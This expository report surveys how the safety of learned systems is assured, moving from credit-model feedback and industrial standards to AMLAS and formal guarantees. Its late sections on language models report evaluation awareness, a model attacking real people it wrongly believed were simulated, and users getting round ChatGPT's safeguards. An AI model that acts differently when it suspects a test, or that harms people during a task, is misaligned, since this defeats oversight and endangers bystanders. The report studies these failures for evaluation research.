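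Underestimates of a group's risk tend to be corrected, because the bank lends to its members, sees them default and adjusts the model's estimate. Tests on approved loans therefore reveal mistaken approvals but not mistaken refusals.

The bank could approve a random 2 percent of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, and count each of them 50 times when estimating error rates. This provides data on the missing group, but it also leads to some bad loans and noisier estimates. A car cannot collect collision data this way. One version of Fulton and Platzer's algorithm experiments more safely. Among the actions that are safe under every remaining model, it favours those that would rule out one of the models.

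Feedback can also invalidate statistical bounds. *On the Impact of Applying Machine Learning in the Decision-Making* (Gheibi, Weyns and Quin, 2021) studies systems that adjust their own settings, such as a wireless network designed to minimize message loss. A learned model predicts the loss for every available setting, and a slower verifier simulates only the most promising ones. The paper bounds the resulting error by combining the errors of the model and the verifier.

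The bound assumes that the training examples are independent and come from one fixed distribution. That assumption fails if the model later retrains only on the settings it passed to the verifier. If the model wrongly rejects a good setting, it may never receive the simulation result that would reveal the mistake.

Guarantees that do not depend on a distribution can hold under feedback. Anisimov and colleagues point out that the states an agent visits change with its policy, so they certify the agent's moves in every dangerous state, even those it rarely visits. Adaptive conformal inference also keeps its long-run coverage under feedback, because its proof allows any sequence of cases. But the bank could not use this method, because it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid.

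## Comparison with established safety engineering

Aircraft, cars and chemical plants depended on software long before anyone considered putting trained networks in them. Engineers developed methods for assuring the safety of that software, and a manufacturer who wants to put the pedestrian detector in a car has to fit it into those methods. These methods start from the harm the whole system could do and work down to how reliable each component must be.

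### How engineers assure a conventional system

The National Academies define risk by how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A system counts as safe when its risk is below the level that society tolerates. That level depends on the use, so the same aircraft can have different tolerable risks in commercial and military service.

Suppose that software in a chemical plant has to close a valve when the pressure in a tank gets too high. The engineers proceed roughly as follows:

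1. **Define the operating domain.** The plant handles listed chemicals within stated temperatures and flow rates.
2. **Find the hazards.** If the valve stays open, the tank can burst.
3. **Set a tolerable failure rate.** The engineers expect the pressure to rise too far once in 10 years, and the regulator tolerates a burst once in 5,000 years. The shut-off may therefore fail at most once in 500 demands.
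4. **Trace requirements to code.** "Close the valve within two seconds once the pressure exceeds 12 bar" leads to particular lines of code, and every line leads back to a requirement. Testers try 11.9, 12.0 and 12.1 bar.
5. **Build in redundancy.** Three pressure sensors vote, so one broken sensor cannot keep the valve open.
6. **Argue the safety case.** This document claims that the plant is acceptably safe, divides the claim into smaller ones, and supports each of those with evidence such as a test report or a proof. It also lists the assumptions.

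IEC 61508 is the general standard for safety-related electronics and software. It grades safety functions by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4. For a function that acts only on demand, SIL 1 allows a failure probability between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10, and each higher level is ten times stricter. The valve, at 1 in 500, needs SIL 2. For a function that acts continuously, SIL 1 allows at most one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, and SIL 4 at most one in 100 million hours. The National Academies give traffic lights as an example of SIL 1 and fly-by-wire flight controls as an example of SIL 4.

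DO-178C covers software in civil aircraft. It has five levels, from A, where a failure would be catastrophic, to E, where it would not affect safety. Higher levels require more evidence about how developers specified, wrote and tested the software, but no level sets a failure rate for the software.

ISO 26262 covers electronics and software in road vehicles. Its safety integrity levels range from A to D, with D the strictest, and depend on how severe an accident would be, how often the dangerous situation arises, and how easily the driver could avoid harm.

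The second edition of IEC 61508 (2010), DO-178C (2011) and the second edition of ISO 26262 (2018) do not explain how to assure a trained network. A newer car standard, ISO 21448 (2022), comes closer to the detector's main problem. It covers systems that work as designed but meet a situation beyond their abilities, as when the detector misses a pedestrian in fog.

### Why testing cannot show extreme reliability

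Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without a failure is e^(−rT). To conclude with 95 percent confidence that the rate is no higher than r, engineers need a test so long that a system with that rate would pass it only 5 percent of the time:

e^(−rT) = 0.05, so T = ln(20)/r ≈ 3/r

Demonstrating a rate of at most one failure in a billion hours takes three billion failure-free hours of testing, or about 342,000 years. Ten thousand copies running continuously would still need 34 years. If one failure occurred during the test, the required total would rise to about 4.7 billion hours. The same formula gives the 0.03 percent upper limit on the error rate after 10,000 test images without an error.

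*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a 1993 paper by NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, examines possible ways around this obstacle, starting with extrapolation. Testers find a bug, programmers remove it, and a model fitted to the falling failure rate predicts how reliable the program will become. In one experiment, removing bugs cut a program's failure probability from 98 percent to 0.08 percent per input. If the trend continued, the program would reach one failure in a billion ten-hour flights after 23 bugs had been removed. But finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing. For the other five programs, finding the last bug would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

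Redundancy looks more promising. Three teams write separate versions of a program, and the system uses the majority output. If each version fails on one run in a million and the failures are independent, at least two fail together on about three runs in a trillion. At one run per second, the system fails about once in 100 million hours. If the failures are not independent, its failure probability could be as high as 1 percent per hour.

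Hardware parts with separate housings and power supplies can reasonably count as independent, but programmers tend to find the same things difficult. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found that joint failures were far more frequent than independence would predict.

A test of feasible length also cannot establish that the versions fail independently. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, so independent versions would fail together about once in 10 billion hours. If they actually fail together once in 10 million hours, a 100-year test would still probably show no joint failure. Engineers might then assume independence and overstate the system's reliability by a factor of about 1,000.

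Systems that rarely have to act are an exception. Butler and Finelli calculate that the test time for the same target falls to 16 days if a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second. This exception does not apply to a detector that processes ten images a second.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, objected to exempting software from the numerical targets that engineers applied to everything else. The best-known target, fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion flight hours, excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini considered the number reasonable, because even at that rate a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in 30 years.

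They also showed why debugging has diminishing returns. In tests of one command-and-control system, the estimated mean time to failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure, but total test time rose from 6,380 to 74,364. Testers find the faults that cause frequent failures first, so the remaining ones take longer to appear, and fixing each one improves reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. Every repair can also introduce a new fault, which only another long test run can rule out.

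Littlewood and Strigini also noted that nobody could use tests from one environment to predict a program's reliability in another. Conventional software therefore had its own version of the distribution-shift problem decades ago.

### What engineers rely on instead

Engineers rely mainly on indirect evidence to support claims of extreme reliability. They keep critical software simple, review it line by line, trace every requirement and prove selected properties. In *Design for Validation*, Johnson and Butler recommend designing systems so that few components interact and proofs remain manageable.

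According to the National Academies, the fatality risk for commercial jets in 2022 was 0.11 per million flights, so a person taking one flight a day would on average have a fatal accident after about 25,000 years. But regulators did not have this operating record when they approved the aircraft. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a 2025 workshop talk, Strigini says that expensive analyses supporting very low accident probabilities are often wrong. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the standard IEC 61508 highly recommends probabilistic testing for validation at SIL 4, but also acknowledges that such tests can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

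Testing has not shown a failure rate as low as one in a billion hours for either conventional flight software or neural networks. Conventional software has stronger indirect evidence, most of which depends on people being able to read and understand the program.

### Where the process fails for a learned component

In March 2026, the consultancy Adelard reported on this problem to Britain's nuclear regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026) concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the same reliability as conventional software. Several of the usual steps fail:

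- **Tracing.** The valve's code contains the number 12, and a reviewer can find it. No weight in the detector corresponds to "stop for pedestrians", so reviewers cannot check whether the developers implemented that requirement.
- **Code coverage.** Testers of conventional software check that their tests have run every part of the code. A network's code consists of a few loops that multiply, add and apply activation functions, and one image runs all of them. Even if the code has a branch for positive and negative inputs to a ReLU, a single image will normally take both, because it switches some units on and others off. Full coverage after one test says almost nothing about the next image.
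- **Boundary tests.** The valve software treats 14 bar like 13 bar, so tests around 12 bar are informative about the rest of the range. Networks can fail far from any boundary that a tester would think of.
- **Repair.** A programmer can correct one line and retest the parts that depend on it. Retraining can change the answer to any input. Adelard expects almost any change to the data or the training process, even a different order of training examples, to require complete revalidation.
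- **Redundancy.** Two networks trained on similar data can make the same mistakes for the same reasons, as Butler and Finelli feared for programmers.

Defining the operating domain becomes harder too. For the valve, a list of permitted temperatures and pressures is enough. Adelard notes that an AI system's domain must also include how often each kind of input occurs, such as the share of driving done at night. The National Academies add that a car may need cameras and another learned component, which makes its own errors, to recognise fog or darkness.

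Adelard describes the British nuclear industry's approach to computer-based systems as having two legs. Developers must show excellent practice at every stage of production, and independent assessors must examine the finished system. Both legs are weaker when the system is a neural network. Good practice for building networks is still changing quickly and cannot prevent faults in the usual way, and assessors can do little with the trained model except test it as a black box.

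### Accuracy of 97 percent and errors of one in a billion

George Pappas, who chaired the National Academies' committee, said that machine learning researchers may be happy with 95 or 97 percent performance, whereas safety-critical systems need error rates of about one in a billion (Frueh, 2025, *Making Machine Learning Safer in High-Stakes Settings*).

Taken literally, the two figures differ by a factor of at least 30 million, but they usually measure different things. Accuracy is a share of predictions, while safety targets typically limit dangerous failures per hour or per flight. At ten images a second, a detector with a 2 percent error rate gets 720 images wrong every hour. Most of these errors do no harm, because the camera captures each pedestrian many times. But errors in successive images are not independent, because the same darkness or unusual clothing affects all of them. If they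 were independent, the detector would miss the same pedestrian ten times in a row with a probability of about one in 10¹⁷. The car's safety depends on how often errors persist, which a test on separate images does not measure.

An average also hides performance in the situations that matter most, such as night driving for the detector. The National Academies attribute much of the gap to learning methods that sacrifice accuracy on rare cases to improve it on common ones. They propose dividing the operating domain into scenarios, such as turning right across a pedestrian crossing, and setting an accuracy target for each based on the possible harm. Developers would then collect data to meet every target, and a separate team would specify and collect the data for verification.

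This proposal would expose the poor performance at night, but it doesn't help with scenarios that nobody has listed. The report therefore recommends detectors of unfamiliar inputs and continual data collection and retraining. It also acknowledges that nobody can check before deployment whether the unfamiliar objects known so far resemble future ones.

### AMLAS, a safety case in six stages

A team at the University of York has worked out how to build a safety case for a learned component. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, call the method AMLAS and explain it with a detector for stop signs:

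1. **Scope.** Engineers derive the component's duties from the hazards of the whole vehicle. The detector must find a stop sign in 95 percent of the video frames taken within 80 metres of it, report a sign that isn't there in less than 1 percent of frames, and place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position.
2. **Requirements.** They translate these duties into measures that developers can use. The detector must reach a mean average precision of at least 0.90, a score that combines missed signs, false detections and errors of position. It must do so across stated levels of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage to the sign. Experts or simulations check that the translation preserves the original intent.
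3. **Data.** The data must be relevant, accurate, balanced and complete. In the example, the images come from Germany, so the team removes signs that do not exist in Britain. It also adds synthetic images because there are too few with heavy rain.
4. **Learning.** Developers record why they chose a type of network and a training method. They test candidate models on internal test data and select one with a suitable balance between missed and false signs.
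5. **Verification.** People independent of the developers test the model on data that the developers have never used, with many difficult cases. Where possible, they add proofs, such as the level of fog up to which no verification image changes its classification.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers run the tests again on the vehicle's own computer, where the software may round the weights. They record every assumption about the hardware and the environment, and set up monitors to check whether the assumptions continue to hold.

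Each stage supplies a pattern for part of the safety case, with blanks for the system's own claims, assumptions and evidence. A regulator can follow the argument from "the vehicle obeys stop signs" down to a test report. This restores some traceability by linking hazards to data and test results, since a network's behaviour cannot be traced to lines of code.

The example also shows that translating a safety requirement into a performance metric can hide a dangerous failure. One detector could miss a few frames of every sign, which a car can tolerate. Another could detect 19 out of 20 signs in every frame where they appear and never detect the twentieth. Both reach 95 percent if testers pool frames from equally long approaches. Mean average precision also pools results, so the safety case needs a separate count of signs that the detector misses altogether.

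Completeness also requires a lot of test data. The six environmental features have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. If only a quarter of them can occur, testing each with 300 independent images would take about 130,000 images. Even if the system made no errors, the tests would show only that the error rate in each combination is at most about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence for each one separately.

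Other teams have applied AMLAS to a system that recommends treatment for sepsis, to automatic emergency braking for pedestrians and to wildfire alerts. These cases show that teams can carry out the method, but they do not measure whether it prevents accidents. Clinical use of a system for diagnosing prostate cancer revealed a hazard that the original analysis had missed. The software could classify a sample correctly and still mark too little of the tissue. Paterson and colleagues also leave important questions open, including how to set precise safety thresholds and how to show that the data are good enough. They designed AMLAS mainly for supervised learning that ends before deployment, and not for language models.

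### How standards and regulators are adapting

Two international documents from 2024 address AI directly. ISO/IEC TR 5469 is a technical report, so it informs engineers but sets no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes. Developers can assure the first with existing safety standards, need additional methods for the second, and have no adequate methods for the third. ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and supplements the existing car standards. It is a publicly available specification, a provisional document that ISO can publish faster than a full standard. Adelard's March 2026 overview still lists the 2024 editions of both. UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, requires developers to maintain an up-to-date safety case.

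The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 for machine learning that assists people or works alongside them. The guidance applies only to models that stop learning before approval. In November 2025, the agency opened a consultation on its first regulatory proposal for AI in aviation.

For nuclear sites, Adelard suggests shifting the argument from the AI component to the system around it. British operators must reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, and an operator could argue this in three ways:

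- **The failure is harmless.** For example, an AI might adjust a control setting within a range in which every value is safe.
- **Something else prevents the harm.** A monitor, a simple fallback controller or a person detects the failure in time.
- **The benefit outweighs the risk.** A robot that sometimes fails may still be safer than sending workers into a radioactive area.

Harmlessness is the strongest of these arguments because it does not depend on a failure rate for the network. But it would also hold for a random number generator, so the operator still has to show that the AI is useful. Adelard recommends developing assurance methods for AI with limited control before attempting fully autonomous systems. It considers systems that keep learning in use almost impossible to justify, except where any future behaviour would be tolerable.

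The National Academies want every learned component to report calibrated uncertainty, so that a car can slow down when its detector is unsure. Adelard warns operators not to rely on confidence scores, because there is little evidence that they match the probability that the component is right. The losses of coverage under shift described earlier support this warning. Slowing down at low confidence is still useful even if the scores are imperfect, but it is dangerous for a car to treat high confidence as a reason to drive faster or ignore another sensor.

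### The methods compared

The table compares the methods in this report with conventional assurance. Its figures for the detector come from the earlier examples.

| Method | Claim | Main assumption | Failure rate it can support | Effect of a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof about the network | No input in a stated set violates the property | The set includes the inputs that will occur, and the computer's arithmetic matches the model | Zero violations inside the set, no claim outside it | New weights need a new proof unless the old one allowed for them |
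| Shift bound | The error rate stays below a limit for every permitted shift | Someone has limited the shift correctly | 10 percent for the detector if no input becomes more than five times as frequent | New weights need a new source test, and a larger shift needs a new bound |
| Prediction from unlabelled data | The new error rate is probably near an estimate | Confidence or agreement still tracks accuracy | No limit; fitted thresholds were off by 1 to 18 percentage points on average | New inputs or weights need a new estimate |
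| Prediction set | The set contains the correct answer with a chosen probability | Calibration cases and new cases are exchangeable | Typically 1 to 10 percent misses | New weights or conditions need new calibration |
| Monitor | False alarms are rare, and a lasting violation eventually triggers an alarm | Labels are correct and come from a representative sample | About 3 percent, shown with 1,500 labels if the true rate is 2 percent | New weights need fresh evidence; a harmful shift should trigger an alarm after a delay |
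| Conventional assurance | The system meets its requirements and the remaining risk is tolerable | The requirements are complete and people understand the design | Targets down to one failure in a billion hours, mostly on indirect evidence | Engineers retest the affected parts |

Rates per image and rates per hour are not interchangeable, but the difference in scale is real. Statistical methods for learned systems typically support error rates of a few percent. Direct testing can support lower rates if failures are rare. For example, one year of operation without a failure shows, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is at most about one per 2,900 hours. Only proofs and indirect evidence can support claims of much lower rates, and proofs about realistic street images do not yet exist.

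### A safety case for the pedestrian detector

No single row of the table would justify putting the detector in a car, but a safety case can combine them. Suppose the operator in the new city wants to show that the car hits a pedestrian at most once in 10 million hours. It limits the car to listed streets, excludes snow, and allows at most 30 percent of driving at night. The main claims could be as follows:

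| Claim | Evidence | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|
| The car stays within its operating domain | Conventional software checks the route, the time and the weather report | Conditions that nobody listed |
| The detector errs on at most 4.4 percent of images there | 113 errors on 3,000 independent labelled images from the city, at 95 percent confidence | The images may not represent later seasons |
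| Small changes in brightness do not alter its answers | Proofs for a sample of images, if the network is small enough | Other images and other changes |
| If the detector misses a pedestrian, the car still stops | A separate radar triggers a simple braking controller | Both may miss the same person |
| The operator notices a rise in errors | Staff label 200 random images a day for a sequential test | Detection can take weeks |
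| Updates preserve the other claims | A change control plan fixes the tests in advance and requires fresh data | The tests may not cover a new kind of failure |

The fourth claim is the weakest. Suppose a pedestrian steps into the car's path once every 100 hours of driving. As the car approaches, the detector never detects one such pedestrian in 1,000, and the radar misses one in 100. If the misses are independent, the car hits a pedestrian once every 10 million hours, which exactly meets the target. If the radar misses every pedestrian the detector misses, collisions are 100 times as frequent.

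Staged crossings with dummies can establish the separate miss rates. At 95 percent confidence, this takes about 3,000 crossings without a miss for the detector and about 300 for the radar. Showing directly that both miss the same pedestrian at most once in 100,000 crossings would take about 300,000 crossings without a joint miss, which is Butler and Finelli's problem again. Assuming independence would avoid nearly all of that testing, but the smaller tests cannot justify the assumption. An unforeseen situation, such as a person lying on the road behind a low obstacle, is just the kind that could defeat both sensors.

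The operator can avoid the assumption by changing the operating domain. On routes with fenced pavements, a pedestrian might step into the car's path only once in 10,000 hours. Even if the radar failed every time the detector did, the car would hit a pedestrian once in 10 million hours. The operator would have to show that the fences keep such encounters this rare and that the detector's miss rate also holds for people who climb over them.

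## General-purpose models and the limits of guarantees

The pedestrian detector has a single task, and a person can check its answer by looking at the image. A large language model accepts any text and may have to write a poem, explain a diagnosis or fix a program. An agent is a language model that also acts, for example by running commands, sending email or changing files. It may take hundreds of steps before anyone looks at the result.

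Most of the guarantees described so far depend on conditions that general-purpose models don't meet. A proof about a network needs a limited set of inputs and a precise property, but nobody can write down which strings of words would help someone make a weapon. Size is another obstacle. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, considered even a model with a few billion parameters far too large for verification tools, and in 2026 the best verifier still failed to settle many properties of vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters. Statistical bounds need a stable mix of inputs, but users find new uses for a model after its release and attackers deliberately change their prompts. Prediction sets are designed to contain the correct answer, but most requests have many acceptable answers.

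### What developers can certify now

Developers can still certify something narrower than the model's overall behaviour, such as a classifier that checks its replies. The language-model judges discussed earlier are classifiers of this kind, and their certificates hold for a fixed mix of prompts. But if only one reply in 1,000 is harmful, a judge with a certified overall error rate of 1 percent could miss every harmful reply.

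Developers can also bound the model's own failure rate on a fixed collection of prompts. They draw prompts at random, count the bad replies and apply the exact binomial bound, as for the detector. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Carroll, 2026) describes how OpenAI makes the collection resemble actual use. The company takes conversations with an earlier model, removes identifying details, and has the new model write the next reply. A study of GPT-5.4 tested this method on kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency later changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The method predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a set of deliberately challenging prompts.

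The method loses precision when failures are very rare (*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, 2026). If 100,000 replayed conversations contain no failure, the failure rate could still be 3 in 100,000, or 30,000 failures in a billion conversations.

A third option is to verify the software that a model writes rather than the model itself. A proof about a program holds no matter who or what wrote it.

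### Forecasting rare failures

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in an evaluation. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so every query has some probability of producing a given behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A query that the model has refused 100 times may still have one chance in 10,000 of getting an answer. The forecast works as follows:

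1. For each evaluation query, estimate the elicitation probability p, either by sampling many replies or by computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence.
2. Convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each, estimate the share of all queries that score at least as high. With 1,000 queries, the highest score gets a share of about 1 in 1,000 and the tenth highest about 1 in 100.
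4. Fit a straight line to the logarithm of this share against the score.
5. Extend the line to a share of 1 in n. The score there is the forecast for the worst of n queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. For one of them, the Gumbel shape, the logarithm of the share falls in a nearly straight line.

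Along the line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides −ln p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1 percent of queries start at a probability of 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1 percent at 10⁻⁴. The exponent has halved, so it should halve again with each further factor of ten. The worst of 10,000 queries would have a probability of about 1 in 100, the worst of 100,000 about 1 in 10, and the worst of a million about 1 in 3. Evaluators can therefore find signs of future misbehavior even in an evaluation where the model never misbehaved.

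Many small risks can also add up. If each of a million queries has a one-in-a-million chance of producing the behaviour, the chance that at least one does is 63 percent. Jones and colleagues call this the aggregate risk.

The tests used queries asking for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, and multiple-choice questions with a power-seeking or similarly misaligned option. The table gives the average error in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means a factor of ten. The simpler method fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones.

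| Forecast | Line through highest scores | Simpler method |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions: probability for the worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Dangerous instructions: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.3 to 4.0 |
| Dangerous instructions: aggregate risk, from 1,000 queries | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: probability for the worst query | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of queries above a threshold | 1.05 | 4.10 |

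The first forecast is only a rough guide, because its average error of 1.7 orders of magnitude is a factor of about 50. Larger evaluations improved the forecasts, and those from 900 queries to 90,000 were within a factor of ten for 86 percent of the misuse cases. The method underestimated the worst query's probability 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for the simpler method.

These tests used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast results for at most 90,000, or for 500,000 by drawing repeatedly from the same queries. Generating the millions or billions of queries in a real deployment would have cost too much, so the accuracy of the forecasts at that scale is unknown. Most of the tests on dangerous instructions measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model could give the same instructions in many other words.

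Later work has addressed the effort needed to measure p properly. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) steers a model towards harmful replies to estimate their probability with fewer samples. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) offers precise estimates of the probability of individual rare events, which could serve as inputs to the forecast.

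### When the forecast is too low

Better measurements do not help if the evaluation lacks the prompts that cause failures. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) considers a model that is likely to comply with a forbidden request on one prompt in 100 million. A million evaluation prompts have only a 1 percent chance of including such a prompt, while ten billion prompts in deployment would include about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts carry little information about its scores on the rare ones, no forecast from common prompts can succeed.

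Schwarzer and Niekum split the forecast error into several parts. Chance variation in the evaluation prompts usually makes the forecast too high. If the true tail is curved instead of straight, the forecast can be wrong in either direction. If the evaluation leaves out a kind of prompt, the forecast is too low.

They then tried the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, using the probability that a reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to illustrate a large error, they used 250 prompts to forecast the worst result among 2,050 others, and the forecast was too low by a factor of about 60. These errors are more worrying than those in the table because an operator relying on the forecast would have been falsely reassured every time.

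Their remedy is to fine-tune the model, using the forecast error as the training loss. To compute this error, they repeatedly split a large set of prompts into a small evaluation set and a large simulated deployment. The model could also reduce the error by becoming as dangerous as the forecast predicts, so they block any adjustment that would raise a prompt's risk score. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, training reduced the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. On the toxic prompts, a more cautious version reduced it by a median factor of 3.3. The loss depends on the prompts developers have collected, so the improvement may not extend to kinds of prompts missing from that collection.

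### Models that suspect a test

Jones and colleagues did not study shifts between evaluation and deployment. One such shift is peculiar to capable models, which may behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended, in 96 percent of cases.

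The change from testing to use can be described as covariate shift. The model's weights stay the same, but test inputs contain clues that real ones lack. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* mentions synthetic data, inconsistent replies from simulated tools, and obstacles that seem designed to test a particular behaviour. Unlike with a shift caused by a new city or a new camera, the model may detect this shift and adjust its behaviour to it.

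Suppose evaluators run 10,000 independent tasks and observe no violations. The usual upper bound on the violation rate is then 0.03 percent, with 95 percent confidence. But if the model suspected a test in 96 percent of the tasks, only 400 tasks are evidence of what it does when it suspects nothing, and the bound from those tasks is 0.75 percent. The density-ratio bound is the same, because tasks without suspicion rise from 4 percent of the total in testing to 100 percent in deployment, which makes them 25 times as frequent. If the model had suspected a test every time, the ratio would be infinite and the tests would provide no bound.

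Even the limit of 0.75 percent assumes that evaluators can tell whenever the model treats a task as a possible test, and that the 400 tasks otherwise resemble real use. Both assumptions are hard to establish. A model can treat a task as a possible test without writing this down, and the tasks it does not treat this way may be the ones that offer no opportunity to misbehave.

The direction of the effect is also uncertain. OpenAI found that models which often reasoned about the test itself respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests, the opposite of what one might expect. Models that did better in the tests still tended to do better in use, so the tests can still be used to compare models, but the resulting ranking does not put an upper limit on any model's failure rate.

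Anthropic examined Mythos 5.2's internal states during automated audits. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that the company linked test awareness to a concrete choice by the model in 43 percent of transcripts, up from 36 percent for Opus 5.5. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, and nobody can correct a test result for it without one.

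Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, during a security evaluation by the institute, Claude Mythos 5 attempted an attack on people unconnected to the evaluation. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the scenario in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned, without valid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model suspected a simulation. Good behaviour is weaker evidence when the model suspects a simulation, because it may depend on that suspicion.

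Replaying real conversations makes models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. Carroll found that they suspected a test about as rarely in replayed conversations as in real traffic. The approach is harder to apply to agents, because somebody has to simulate the files and tools they use, and a mistake in the simulation can reveal the test. Sequential monitoring avoids the gap between testing and deployment by using deployment data, but it only starts after release, and someone still has to recognise the violations.

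### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) argues that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testing always assumes that test conditions are sufficiently similar to conditions in use. A system that can tell when it is being tested could exploit this assumption. ChatGPT's developers evaluated it for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper draws a comparison with bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a deeper theory of structures later cut the rate to below 0.4 percent.

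The proposal has three parts:

- **A world model** describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings. It has to allow for uncertainty, including uncertainty that nobody can express as a probability.
- **A safety specification** states which effects are acceptable, for example as a maximum probability of serious harm per year. Ideally, society would choose this limit through public deliberation.
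- **A verifier** produces a certificate that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

If there are several plausible world models, the verifier could be required to show that

P_w(violation of the specification) ≤ ε for every world model w in the agreed set

where ε is the acceptable risk. The result can be a proof that no violation is possible, a sound upper limit on its probability, or an estimate of such a limit that converges as the computer does more work.

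The world model is necessary because the important properties concern outcomes. Engineers can check that an agent never sets a valve above 80 percent without knowing what the valve does, because that property concerns only the agent's outputs. Proving that the tank never bursts requires a model of the tank. The proof about the taxiing aircraft was a small example of the whole scheme, with an image generator and two equations of motion as the world model and staying on the runway as the specification.

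Dalrymple and colleagues also see a role for more familiar methods, such as combining several detectors of malicious prompts. Multiplying the detectors' miss rates assumes that they fail independently, the same assumption that weakened the safety case for the car with a camera and radar.

### Objections to the world model

Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the implementation and reality. A proof can connect the specification to the implementation, but errors can still enter between the desired properties and the specification, or between the implementation and reality. In his view, the 2024 proposal only moves the problem to the world model, because someone still has to show that the model matches the world. He would prefer to spend the time examining specific threats directly.

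His main example is an earlier proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that their products are safe for humans. Biologists do not know what much of the genetic material in the human body does, so they cannot write the necessary model. Other critics add that even a perfect model would need accurate data about the starting conditions. Google researchers spent years mapping about one-millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At best, these critics expect guarantees about rough approximations of the physical world over short periods.

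Engineers on the Perseverance mission to Mars used formal verification to check the landing software for internal faults, but they had no proof that the spacecraft would land. One analysis attributes about a fifth of the risk of failure in Mars missions to software, so eliminating that part would still leave four fifths of the risk.

Defenders of formal guarantees reply that many useful ones are much narrower. For example, a DNA synthesiser could be proven to refuse every sequence on a list of known pathogens without a model of the human body. This answers the objection for listed pathogens, but not for new viruses, which are a large part of the concern about AI and biology.

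Another reply is that a world model can be useful without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues ask for models that err on the side of caution by including more possible effects than will occur. The earlier braking example did this by assuming the worst acceleration the learned controller could command. This works for brakes because engineers can put narrow limits on what a car can do in 0.3 seconds, but nobody can put similar limits on how a reader will respond to a persuasive message. A cautious model would have to allow almost any response, so the verifier would reject almost every message. The proposal is therefore most convincing for systems with a few measurable effects and least convincing for an assistant that talks to the public.

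### Larger proofs and missing specifications

AI has weakened one of the older objections to formal verification, that proofs take too much expert work. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) reports that verifying the 9,300 lines of seL4, an operating system kernel, took about 27 person-years. On a 2025 benchmark with more than 12,000 specifications, general-purpose models produced verified code for 82 percent of tasks in one proof language, 44 percent in another and 27 percent in a third.

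In November 2026, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the company's model Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

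However, the Riemann hypothesis came with a specification, because mathematicians had agreed on its exact statement long before. It concerns numbers, so it needs no model of the physical world. Someone who trusts the proof checker has to read only the definitions and the final statement, not the millions of lines between them. No corresponding statement exists for an agent that manages a company's email, and a faster search for proofs does not supply one.

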